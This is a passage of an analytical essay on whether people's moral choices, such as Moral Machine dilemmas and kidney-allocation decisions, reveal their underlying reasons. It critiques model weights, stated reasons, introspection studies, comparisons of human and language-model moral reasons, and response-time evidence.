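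The disagreements between the Hybrid and the network suggested two new principles, saving humans over animals and saving the young over the old. The Moral Machine's designers had built both contrasts into the dilemmas without telling participants, along with four others (sex, fitness, social status and the number of lives). Adding all six raised accuracy to 76.0%. In later rounds, the researchers added principles about pregnant women, doctors and criminals, then combinations of these with the crossing signal and the car's direction. They stopped when the readable model was as close as possible to the network.

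This method can miss a mistake that both models make, because they will then agree. The two models also still disagreed on some cases late in the process, when their overall accuracy differed by less than half a point. In each of the five largest disagreements, the readable model predicted that 55–57% of people would make a choice that only 27–32% made.

### What the weights don't settle

Agrawal and colleagues describe the refined model as entirely interpretable, and they list all of its more than 200 weights. For comparison, they tried an automatic method. It started with 1,562 features, including combinations of two or three of the Hybrid's features, and repeatedly discarded those whose weights might be zero. The resulting model was one point less accurate but had very different weights.

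| Character | Weight in the refined model (76.8% accurate) | Weight in the automatic model (75.8% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Girl | 0.47 | 1.29 |
| Man | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Old man | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Dog | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The refined model's weights, taken alone, imply that a dog matters about as much as a man and more than an old man. The model doesn't predict that people would save the dog, though, because another principle favours the humans whenever one side has only humans and the other only animals. The automatic model has no such principle, so its character weights must capture the preference for humans over animals. Because a character's weight depends on what else is in the formula, it would be misleading to read either column as a list of what people care about.

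In the refined model, too, different sets of weights appear to give exactly the same predictions. In dilemmas between humans and animals, the model gives a weight of 1.034 to being the human side, 0.828 to being the human side with the car heading towards it, and −0.207 to being the animal side with the car heading towards it. If the features mean what their names suggest, changing these weights to 0, 1.862 and −1.241 would leave every prediction the same. The human side would still score 1.862 higher when the car was heading for the humans and 1.241 higher when it was heading for the animals.

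The first set of weights describes a general preference for humans that is stronger when they are in danger, while the second describes two separate preferences and no general one. The same redundancy seems to affect all 21 groups of principles, because in each group the first weight equals the second minus the third, to within rounding. Logistic regression software produces this pattern when it penalises large weights and some features are redundant. If that happened here, the penalty rather than the choices set the general preference at 1.034.

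Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, explained the same website's data with different reasons. They gave weights to 18 abstract features, such as being female, old or a doctor, and valued each character by adding up the weights of its features. A model with one weight per character can match all of these values by giving each character, such as the female doctor, the sum of its features' weights. The first model implies that people value doctors and women, while the second implies that they value each type of character separately. Telling the models apart would require judgments about a character that the website never shows, such as an old doctor.

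Kim and colleagues also estimated weights for individual respondents. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, used the pattern in the person's group to fill in what those answers left open, and predicted the next five. Accuracy improved as the group grew. But eight answers can't determine 18 weights, so each person's apparent values must come largely from other people's choices.

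### Three follow-up experiments

To check patterns found during the refinement, Agrawal and colleagues preregistered their predictions and recruited 2,086 people through an online marketplace. Each participant answered 28 dilemmas, 14 of which tested the predictions.

The first experiment tested whether people deny criminals the protection they give other humans. Participants chose to save either a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. 63–78% saved the criminal and 79–91% saved the other humans, depending on the crossing signal and the car's direction. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

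The researchers conclude that participants didn't treat criminals as fully human. They argue that the weight given to criminals already includes any desire to punish them or belief that their survival does less good, but that the model still needed a special exception for choices between criminals and animals. The experiment confirms that people save criminals less often, but it doesn't show why, because people who just gave criminals a low weight would also save them less often. A better test would be whether being a criminal counts more heavily against someone when the alternative is a dog than when it is another human.

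In the second experiment, participants chose between a child and an old person, sometimes with an identical adult added to each side. In a model that adds up weights, the two adults cancel out. In the Moral Machine data, they canceled out when the child was crossing legally but not when the child was crossing illegally. For example, when the car was heading for a boy who was crossing illegally, 64% of people saved him if he was alone, but only 52% saved his side if an adult was added to each side. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who breaks the law but not an adult who does.

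Three of the four predicted differences were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed no significant difference. However, the appendix table reports the effect in the opposite direction from the text, with the boy's side saved 71% of the time with the adult and 64% without. The column headings may be swapped. The tests checked only whether the percentages differed, so a reversed effect would also have counted as a success.

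The third experiment used dilemmas without a crossing signal. When the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, people treated the pedestrians as halfway between crossing legally and crossing illegally. When it was heading for a man or a large person, they treated that person almost as a lawbreaker. Only 14% saved the man when there was no signal, compared with a midpoint of 25% between the legal and illegal cases. The results matched all eight predictions. The researchers conjecture that people assume whatever suits the choice they already want to make. That would explain the pattern, but the experiment did not measure what people assumed.

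### Kidney choices, one person at a time

The Moral Machine models describe millions of people at once, so a low ceiling may reflect disagreement between people, inconsistency within each person, or both. Cousins and colleagues modelled individuals instead. They used data from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney. The cleaned data included about 383 choices from each of 15 people in Study One and 330 from each of 40 people in Study Two.

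Cousins and colleagues designed a model to resemble the way people decide. It first edits each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into "some" or "none", and one feature can affect how it edits the others. It then adds up the results for each patient and compares the totals. They tested two versions of this model against ten standard ones. The averages below include simulated choosers, whose rules the researchers wrote.

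| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model, fitted by log loss | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Additive model with curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

In Study One, eight of the twelve models had an average accuracy of 89% or 90%. Logistic regression, which cannot represent a threshold, did as well as a model designed around thresholds. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) reviewed 277 studies in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* and warned that standard linear models are risky for moral decisions because people often rely on rules of thumb, emotions and duties. The kidney results are no reason to dismiss this warning, because a linear model can predict people's choices even if it misdescribes how they decide.

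For one participant, P4, the two-stage model predicted 78% of choices correctly, logistic regression 76% and the decision tree 70%. The first two accuracies each varied by four or five points depending on which choices the researchers held back, so the two-point gap is weak evidence that the two-stage model is better. According to that model, P4 cares mostly about dependents and alcohol and hardly at all about past crimes. In the model, having one dependent instead of none matters much more than having two instead of one, and the years a patient would gain matter only if that patient has no dependents.

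The logistic model matches the most accurate model on the importance of dependents, alcohol and crimes, but it has no thresholds or interactions. The decision tree is the least accurate model, but like the most accurate one, it has a threshold for dependents and a special role for years gained. It doesn't show that crimes are irrelevant, however.

Suppose two patients each have one dependent and differ only in the years they would gain. The two-stage model predicts that P4 will be indifferent, whereas any logistic model with a positive weight on years gained predicts that P4 will favour the patient who would gain more. If the features vary at random, only about six of 383 pairs will consist of patients who have dependents and differ only in years gained. P4's ordinary choices therefore provide little evidence about whether years gained stop mattering once a patient has dependents.

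### Is the best-fitting model the right one?

Nobody knows P4's real rule, but the simulated choosers' rules are known, so models can be checked against them. The five simulated choosers made 1,000 choices each, using rules based on what people had told Keswani and colleagues in interviews. One chooser favours any patient with dependents over one without, and considers years gained only if both patients have dependents. Another gives each extra year less weight than the one before. The two-stage model predicted four of the five choosers better than logistic regression and the neural network did, and its fitted curves reproduced features such as the first chooser's thresholds. In these four cases, the model that predicted best also gave a more accurate account of the rule.

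This was a favourable test, because the researchers designed the two-stage model to represent rules like these. The exception was a chooser who counts how many features favour each patient and picks the one with the higher count. This rule is easy to state, but no model that gives each patient a single score can reproduce it. Suppose three patients score as follows on three features, and higher is always better:

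| Patient | Dependents | Years gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on two features, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A model that gives each patient a single score would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. The two-stage model gives each patient such a score, so it cannot represent this chooser's true rule, and its best fit must describe a different rule.

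The simulated results may also explain why the models predicted real people's choices equally well. Logistic regression was four points behind the two-stage model on the simulated choosers but level with it in Study One. Each feature in that study had only three values, such as zero, one or two dependents, so a straight line could misrepresent a threshold only at the middle value. Participants might have used thresholds as much as the simulated choosers did without this being detectable in the survey data.

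### When people change their answers

Boerstler and colleagues had collected these choices to find out whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated. Participants answered 60 comparisons in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons, three meant to be easy and three controversial, appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled. The analysis covered the 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two who had answered at least 300 questions.

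The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their more frequent answer. In Study Two, average stability was above 99% for the easy comparisons and 86–88% for the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer. These figures slightly overstate consistency, because even someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score 59% on average, not 50%.

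Inattention doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers, since they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 in one comparison). The number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain the changes either. People changed their answers most often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals. Kim and colleagues found a related pattern in the Moral Machine, where people took longest over the dilemmas that the researchers' model rated as closest.

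Instability limits how accurately any model can predict a person's choices. If someone picks patient A 86% of the time in some comparison, no model given only information about the patients can predict that choice correctly more than 86% of the time in the long run. Average stability across the repeated comparisons in Study Two was 93%. That isn't a ceiling for the whole survey, because half of these comparisons were deliberately easy. But it suggests that models with 89% or 90% accuracy have little room for improvement, and that much of their error is not due to a missing reason.

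Instability also makes rival models harder to tell apart, because models with slightly different weights disagree mainly about close cases, where people's choices are least consistent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that researchers need difficult comparisons to learn at what point a person's choice changes, but get the least reliable answers from them.

They also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study One, logistic models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 84.8% of pairs on average. To see how much disagreement comes from the fitting alone, the researchers simulated a chooser who always gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents and breaks ties by alcohol, crimes and years gained, in that order. Models fitted to this perfectly consistent chooser's decisions agreed on only 90.3%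 of pairs.

That result shows a near tie directly. A logistic model with weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 (with the signs reversed for alcohol and crimes) always matches this chooser's rule. The models disagreed on about one pair in ten only because 60 choices are too few to determine the weights. This lack of data accounts for almost two-thirds of the disagreement between a real person's sessions.

Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated chooser never makes mistakes, and a person with fixed priorities who sometimes did would also produce models that agreed less often. The comparison therefore can't separate changing priorities from careless answers. Models of different people agreed on 79.9% of pairs, only five points less than models of the same person. That gap probably understates the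 difference, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which reduces the disagreement due to limited data.

### People without settled weights

Some people may have no exact weights to recover. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently on different days while following a stable strategy. Others may be torn between considerations they can't compare. Both groups must still pick a patient in the survey, and the model treats the pick as a preference plus noise.

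*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that forced choices record a clear preference and an arbitrary pick in the same way, although the two may deserve different moral authority. The person might have found the comparison clear, felt torn over a weighty decision, or thought it too trivial to settle. If people resolve their indecision in a way the model doesn't allow for, the fitted weights can also misrepresent their priorities.

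*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a similar limit for anonymous, pooled choices. Such data can't show whether people have lasting differences or wanted to give an answer that the survey didn't offer. The paper constructs three populations that produce identical choice data but call for different responses from an AI system: averaging out the noise, adapting to each user, or asking further questions. To tell these populations apart, researchers would have to ask the same people again or let them say they were undecided.

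The kidney data support a moderate version of the view that people lack settled weights. Participants almost never wavered when one patient was clearly better by their own standards, so their choices were not arbitrary. But some may have only a rough exchange rate, such as one dependent being worth between two and six years of life. For them, a range of weights that fit nearly as well as the best ones would partly reflect imprecision in their own values, and we should not expect more data to narrow that range to a single value.

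### The missing Rashomon set

No published study appears to have enumerated a Rashomon set for moral choices, or calculated how much the near-best models of one person can rely on each feature. Boerstler and colleagues came closest when they checked their own method. They randomly split each participant's data 30 times, fitted a model for each split, and compared the best model with others that were 4–6% less accurate. The models made the same prediction for 90–98% of all possible comparisons, and the researchers concluded that multiplicity was not a problem for their analysis.

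That check is a reasonable way to measure whether predictions were stable, but it is weaker evidence about reasons. Thirty random divisions won't necessarily find the near-best models that differ most, and the check compared only the models' predictions, not their weights. Study Two had 5.76 million possible comparisons, so even with 98% agreement, two models of the same person would choose different patients in about 115,000 of them.

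The likely size of these sets therefore has to be inferred. Rudin and colleagues report that data sets with large Rashomon sets also tend to have simple models that predict well, and logistic regression, a simple model, does well on the kidney data. These people's answers are also noisy, which usually enlarges the set. However, most of the kidney comparisons used randomly chosen features, so years gained and dependents were not strongly correlated. That correlation caused the near tie between Models G and Y. Without it, several hundred answers from one person may be enough to determine the relative importance of such features fairly well. It is probably much less certain whether the person uses thresholds and whether one feature changes the importance of another.

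## Evidence from stated reasons and from the process of deciding

A few hundred choices about which patient should get a kidney may not show whether someone counts a patient's dependents or only cares whether there are any. Asking people for their reasons can separate two models that predict the same choices, because people who follow different rules may explain those choices differently. A stated reason is stronger evidence if people cite it much more often when it is their actual reason than when it isn't.

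In the version of the example where the younger patient always gains more years, no number of choices can separate Models G and Y, but people's stated reasons can still provide evidence. Suppose that 80% of people who decide by years gained give that as their reason, but that 30% of people who decide by youth also say "years gained", because it sounds less like discrimination. The answer "years gained" then multiplies the odds of Model G over Model Y by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. In the original version, where the two features favored different patients in 2% of pairs, it would take about 29 choices on average to provide as much evidence.

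Asking the same person again adds little evidence, because someone who disguises their reason once will probably do so again. If everyone said "years gained" whatever rule they used, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the answer would provide no evidence about the rule.

### Training a model on reasons

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use people's stated reasons in training reward models for robots. In one example, a robot arm has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A reward model that rewards redness fits these choices perfectly, but it will score the small box higher if the colours are swapped. The person could prevent this by adding the reason "because it picks up the large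 box".

To use that sentence, the method puts the robot's behaviour and the reason into the same mathematical space. A neural network called an encoder turns each attempt by the robot, τ, into a list of numbers, φ. A language model, which stays fixed during training, turns the description of the task into a list of the same length, θ, and the reason into another, ψ. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, so the reason has a direction. The reward for an attempt is φ · θ. The method splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

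φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ, which add up to the original reward.

For example, suppose each list has only two numbers, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.5, 0.5). The encoder represents the preferred attempt as (4, 3) and the other as (1, −1). The preferred attempt leads by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 along the reason and by 0.5 × 4 = 2 in the remainder. An ordinary reward model would put the full 3.5 into the logistic formula. Hwang and colleagues put in only the 1.5, and training adjusts the encoder until this part predicts the preferences by itself. A penalty equal to the square of the remainder's lead, here 2² = 4, pushes the two remainders towards equality. A milder version of the method only encourages the lead along the reason to exceed the lead in the remainder. In both versions, another penalty keeps the part along the reason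 from making up the whole reward.

In the main experiment, a simulated arm always had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red when the task was picking up a cube and blue when the task was placing or pushing one. The reason was always that the cube was larger. The table gives the accuracy for picking, before and after the colours were swapped, when the reward model received either numerical descriptions of the scene or camera images. Except in the first row, training combined picking with one task in which the larger cube was blue.

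| Training | Numerical data, original colours | Numerical data, swapped | Images, original colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, one task | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Choices only, two tasks | 95% | 60% | 87% | 17% |
| Reason as an extra score to predict | 94% | 62% | 85% | 29% |
| Split reward, milder version | 97% | 63% | 94% | 43% |
| Split reward, equal remainders | 99% | 82% | 98% | 71% |

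A model that relied only on size would score 100% after the swap, and one that relied only on colour would score 0%. With images, the models trained on choices alone had therefore learned to rely mostly on colour. The strict version of the split did much better, and with images from four tasks it scored at least 96% on every task after the swap.

The words alone don't teach the encoder to distinguish size from color. Nothing in the training specifies what a large cube looks like, so an encoder trained only on the picking task could represent redness along the direction for "the cube is larger" and satisfy every part of the training. But the same reason accompanied a red cube in one task and a blue cube in the other, and size is the simplest property that fits both. The reason probably helped by linking the two tasks, since models trained on the choices alone could learn to value red for picking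 and blue for placing.

Removing the penalty on the remainder also lowered average accuracy after the swap, from 87% to 73% in the two-task version with numerical data. Training therefore has to stop other features from explaining the preference, as well as allow the stated reason to explain it. Not every choice needed a reason. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with one, accuracy for picking after the swap was 78%, compared with 54% for choices alone.

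A computer program generated all the preferences and reasons in these experiments. With the cubes, the stated reason was always true and complete. In other tasks, where several considerations mattered, the program chose a reason at random, with those that had contributed more to the preference more likely to be chosen. The simulated people were therefore honest and understood their own preferences. If a real person gave the wrong reason, the same method would push the model towards the wrong feature.

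### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people explaining their own behaviour rarely observe the mental process behind it, and instead apply general theories about what plausibly causes such behaviour. These explanations are correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

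In their best-known study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of this study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to detect. A shopper who said that the last pair felt smoother may have reported their reason correctly without knowing that position had affected how the stockings felt. Similarly, someone could know that they value years gained without noticing that they favour whichever patient appears first.

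People may also follow a moral principle that they can't state. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), Cushman, Young and Hauser gave people pairs of scenarios that differed in a single respect. They tested three principles: that causing harm by acting is worse than allowing it, that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a side effect, and that harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it. Participants who judged the two scenarios in a pair differently then had to explain why. About four in five gave an adequate explanation when the scenarios differed in whether someone acted, about three in five when they differed in contact, and only about one in three when they differed in whether the harm was a means or a side effect. So if a person doesn't mention a consideration, that is only weak evidence that it didn't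 affect their judgment.

People can also offer reasons for views they never expressed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. When the participant turned the first page, a hidden paper slip came off it, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. For example, a statement that large-scale government surveillance of email ought to be forbidden now said that it ought to be permitted. The ratings stayed the same, so participants appeared to have taken the opposite view. The experimenter then asked them to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

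Participants noticed 41% of the reversals of their answers immediately, or 47% counting those they later claimed to have noticed. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued coherently for it. People were better at noticing reversals of their strongest views, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

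The experiment shows that an explanation given afterwards can follow the recorded answer instead of whatever led to the original one, though people may still have had reasons for their original answers. The experimenter also repeated the false answer to them, which may have made it more convincing. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for reasons while people are deciding, but some decisions may have no clear reason to report even then. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* links confident but invented explanations to such decisions. If this applies to moral choices, people's explanations are least reliable in close cases, where their choices are also least consistent.

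More recent work is more favourable to self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices. The average within-participant correlation was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of choices between films.

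About half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, so they could get a nearly perfect score just by naming it. Without these participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average of 0.44.

Nisbett and Wilson's account implies that an outsider with the same general theories should explain a person's choices as well as that person can. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants therefore knew something about their choices that was not in the record the observers saw. They might have been directly aware of the process, or they might have remembered similar choices or known in advance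 what they like. Either kind of knowledge would help a researcher choose between models that predict equally well.

Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. The researchers asked about three shortcuts: using only one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute used, and considering which option was better on an attribute but not by how much. Between 35% and 47% of participants described their whole method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from random guessing. Those who had probably used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who probably hadn't. In terms of the kidney calculation, such a report roughly doubles the odds that the person used the shortcut. The true increase may be larger, because the fitted models sometimes misclassify people.

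Kidney choices also leave more doubt about thresholds and interactions than about the main weights. If Morris and colleagues' results apply to moral choices, people's reports are least reliable about thresholds and interactions, which is where researchers most need them.

The reports are also hard to check. Morris and colleagues treated the fitted weights as the truth, which makes sense only where the choices are enough to determine the weights. When two models are exactly tied, the choices can't be used to check the stated reason. A researcher then has to assume that people who report accurately where their reports can be checked also do so where they can't.

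The studies are compatible if people know how they weighed the considerations presented to them but often miss other influences. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes in a table and told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, whereas nobody drew the shoppers' attention to position. Kidney surveys also list the relevant features, so they are more like the home choices than the shoppers' choices. However, few people mind admitting that they care about a home's kitchen, whereas Morris and colleagues point out that in social choices people may prefer not to know about their biases, or may hide them.

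### What the kidney interviews add

Keswani and colleagues' interviews show that stated reasons can reveal differences between people who make the same moral choice. The 20 participants explained their thinking as they chose between patients. In one comparison, Patient A had a dependent and would gain ten years of life, while Patient B had no dependents and would gain twenty. Twelve people chose A. One did so mainly for the dependent's sake, because ten more years could let a child grow up before losing a parent. Another thought the other features cancelled out and chose A because A had waited longer.

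Even people who used the same feature had different reasons for using it. Some favoured the patients who had waited longest because those patients' need was more urgent, some because those patients had suffered more on dialysis, and some because it was fair to respect the queue. People counted heavy drinking against a patient either because it suggested the patient would take poor care of the new kidney or because they thought the patient was partly to blame for the illness. These two reasons imply different choices if a patient has since stopped drinking. Freedman and colleagues' survey described only drinking before diagnosis, so it could not have distinguished between the two reasons.

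The interviews also help researchers decide what kinds of model to compare, because they reveal rules that researchers might not think to look for in choice data. Ten participants described thresholds or other nonlinear ways of using a feature. Some saw no difference between one dependent and two. Others considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients live an average of five to ten years on dialysis. One participant gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar.

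Most participants liked the idea of giving each feature a weight, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Some confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Four changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while discussing it. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then used those hours as a sign of quality of life.

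Asking people for their reasons can therefore change those reasons. This makes the original choices harder to explain, but it may help researchers learn what people value after reflection. The interviews can't show how accurate the explanations were, because each person made only three choices. The interviews are most useful for suggesting hypotheses that researchers can test on longer records of choices.

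### Comparing people's reasons with those of language models

Language models also give reasons for their moral judgements, which researchers can compare with people's reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used 500 short cases selected from the ETHICS benchmark. Seven language models and three annotators from a pool of five judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority verdict in 88–89% of cases. The annotators agreed with one another on 88% of verdicts.

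Annotators and models that judged an everyday action to be wrong also had to select one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured agreement between two selections by Jaccard overlap, the number of principles in both selections divided by the number in at least one. If one annotator picks harm and truthfulness and a model picks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3. For some other questions, annotators and models chose a single reason, and the researchers counted how often two answers matched.

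| Reasons compared | Between people | Between people and models | Among the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday actions (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, duties and excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| What is wrong with the excuse (matches) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Whether someone deserves something (matches) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that models can reach the same verdicts as people on different moral grounds. The figures show that agreement on verdicts doesn't imply agreement on reasons. But this is also true of people, since annotators who usually reached the same verdict had an average overlap of only 0.420. The narrower claim that models reason differently from people rests on the much smaller gap between 0.420 and 0.350.

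Machidon and colleagues give no margin of error for this gap, and the human figure depends on the habits of five people with a similar Central European background. The figure for people and models includes four smaller open models. Jaccard overlap also falls whenever one side selects more principles than the other. If a person selects only harm and a model selects harm and respect, the overlap drops to 0.5 even though they agree about harm.

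However, the gap may understate the difference. Suppose 60% of people cite harm in some case and 40% cite dishonesty. Two random people will match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a model that always cites harm will match a random person 60% of the time. A consistent model with typical human priorities should therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other. The three leading models were much more consistent with one another than the annotators were, so a score below the human one suggests that the models' priorities differ from people's.

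The differences in particular answers support the same conclusion. When asked what was wrong with an excuse, annotators most often said it was irrelevant to the duty (38%), while the leading models most often said it was morally wrong (57%). In one case, someone refuses to pay a toll because they have stolen the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong. This difference could partly reflect how they understood the question, since the theft is both wrong and irrelevant to the toll. The study gives good evidence that the models select different categories from the annotators, but weaker evidence that they have different moral priorities.

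*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026), a study with far more people, found a larger difference. It compared language models with members of an online forum on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models' ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, and people's ten most common made up only 35%. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, but autonomy made up 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The comparison made this result somewhat more likely, because many people replied to each dilemma, while a single model's answers come from one source. People had also read the original posts, but the models saw more abstract retellings, which may have lacked details that bring other values to mind.

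Neither study shows what caused the models' verdicts. Machidon and colleagues say their results concern the reasons models express, not how the models reason internally. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), earlier research found that models' explanations sometimes systematically fail to describe the factors behind their decisions. A model may cite respect more often than people do but rely on the same features of a case, or cite the same principles as people but rely on something else. Benchmarks that grade a model's written moral reasoning, such as *MOREBENCH* (2025), have the same limitation.

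Models' reports can nonetheless contain some information about how they choose. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five attributes of something like a flat or a refrigerator. The models saw 50 example choices for each character but never the weights. When the researchers asked the trained models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, their answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights fitted to their new choices. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not just guessing what most buyers want.

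Training the models to report the correct weights for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. These results resemble Morris and colleagues' findings for people, but the choices were between things like flats and refrigerators, not moral ones. Moral choices add a complication, because a model that a company has trained to sound considerate may cite respect whether or not respect affects its choices.

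### Response times and information search

Researchers can also watch how someone decides without asking for an explanation. The easiest measure is how long each choice takes. Psychologists often explain response times with a drift-diffusion model, in which a running total of evidence moves up or down at random until it reaches an upper or a lower boundary. Reaching the upper boundary means choosing A, and reaching the lower one means choosing B. The average speed of the total, called the drift rate, depends on the difference in value between the options, as *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* explains. In the simplest version, with drift rate v, boundaries at a and −a, and a standard amount of noise,

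P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average time = (a / v) × (e^(av) − e^(−av)) / (e^(av) + e^(−av)).

The probability of choosing A again follows the logistic formula, with 2av as A's lead. Choices alone can therefore identify only the product of a and v, but response times can separate them. A person with a = 1 and v = 1 picks A 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. A second person with a = 2 and v = 0.5 also picks A 88% of the time but takes 3.05 seconds on average, because they see less difference between the options and wait for more evidence before deciding. Both times exclude the time needed to read the case.

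Response times can help identify a person's reason even when the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the younger patient in every pair would also gain more years, and someone always chooses that patient. In one pair, the patients are 30 and 60 years old and would gain 20 and 15 years. In another, they are 50 and 55 and would gain 20 and 5 years. A person who decides by youth should choose faster in the first pair, where the age gap is larger, and one who decides by years gained should choose faster in the second. With a = 3, doubling the drift rate from 1 to 2 halves the average time but hardly affects the choice, which has a probability above 99.7% either way.

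Some evidence suggests that moral choices follow this pattern. Keswani and colleagues' participants seemed to decide quickly when every feature they cared about favoured the same patient, and Moral Machine respondents were slowest in cases that were close according to the fitted model. But these findings only confirm that close cases take longer. To tell Models G and Y apart, a researcher would need to vary the two gaps independently, as in the example, and collect enough responses to average out differences in reading speed, practice and tiredness.

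Response times don't help distinguish two models if both give the same difference in value between the options in every case. One person may add up each patient's good points and compare the totals, while another compares the patients on each feature and adds up the differences. With linear weights, both methods give one patient the same lead over the other, so a simple drift-diffusion model predicts the same choices and times for both people. Similarly, the person who objects to lying and the person who only dreads the distrust that follows attach the same total value to a lie, so they would hesitate equally. Sullivan and Huettel (2021) note that even highly accurate versions of the drift-diffusion model leave out the distinct contributions of different attributes. They propose a version that includes several attributes and allows for changes over time. This version can represent a person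 who considers dependents before years gained, but the order in which features enter a decision doesn't show how important they are.

Recording what people look at gives more direct evidence about individual features. A researcher can hide each feature behind a box on the screen and record which boxes the person opens, or track their eye movements. If someone never opens the box with the patients' ages, age cannot have affected the choice unless they guessed it from something else. This would rule out Model Y even if youth and years gained always favoured the same patient. Researchers could also use these records to check stated reasons. One of Keswani and colleagues' participants said they would not even look at how long the patients had been waiting, and a record of their search could confirm this.

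Looking at a feature is much weaker evidence that it matters. People may open a box out of curiosity, or look at age only to estimate how many years a patient has left. If they open every box, the record doesn't show whether they added up the features, applied thresholds or used one feature to break a tie. Hiding the features may also change how people decide, because uncovering each one takes effort. In the lying example, someone who, before deciding what to say, checks whether a lie would be discovered probably cares about being found out, but they may also object to lying.

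## Evidence from changing one thing at a time

Researchers can also learn more from choices alone by deciding which choices people face. Models G and Y are nearly tied because the younger patient usually gains more years. This pattern comes from the patients rather than the person choosing, so a researcher who writes the cases can break it by describing an older patient who would gain more years.

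### Pairs that break the correlation

The simplest designed case is a pair of patients who differ in one feature. If both are 50 years old and one would gain 15 years and the other 5, Model G gives the first patient a 90% chance of being chosen. Model Y doesn't use years gained, so it predicts 50%. Such a pair tests whether a feature matters by itself, but not how it compares with other features or how the person combines them. Cousins and colleagues describe two common shortcuts: counting the features that favour each patient, and going by the most important feature on which the patients differ. When only one feature differs, both shortcuts favour the same patient as a weighted sum does.

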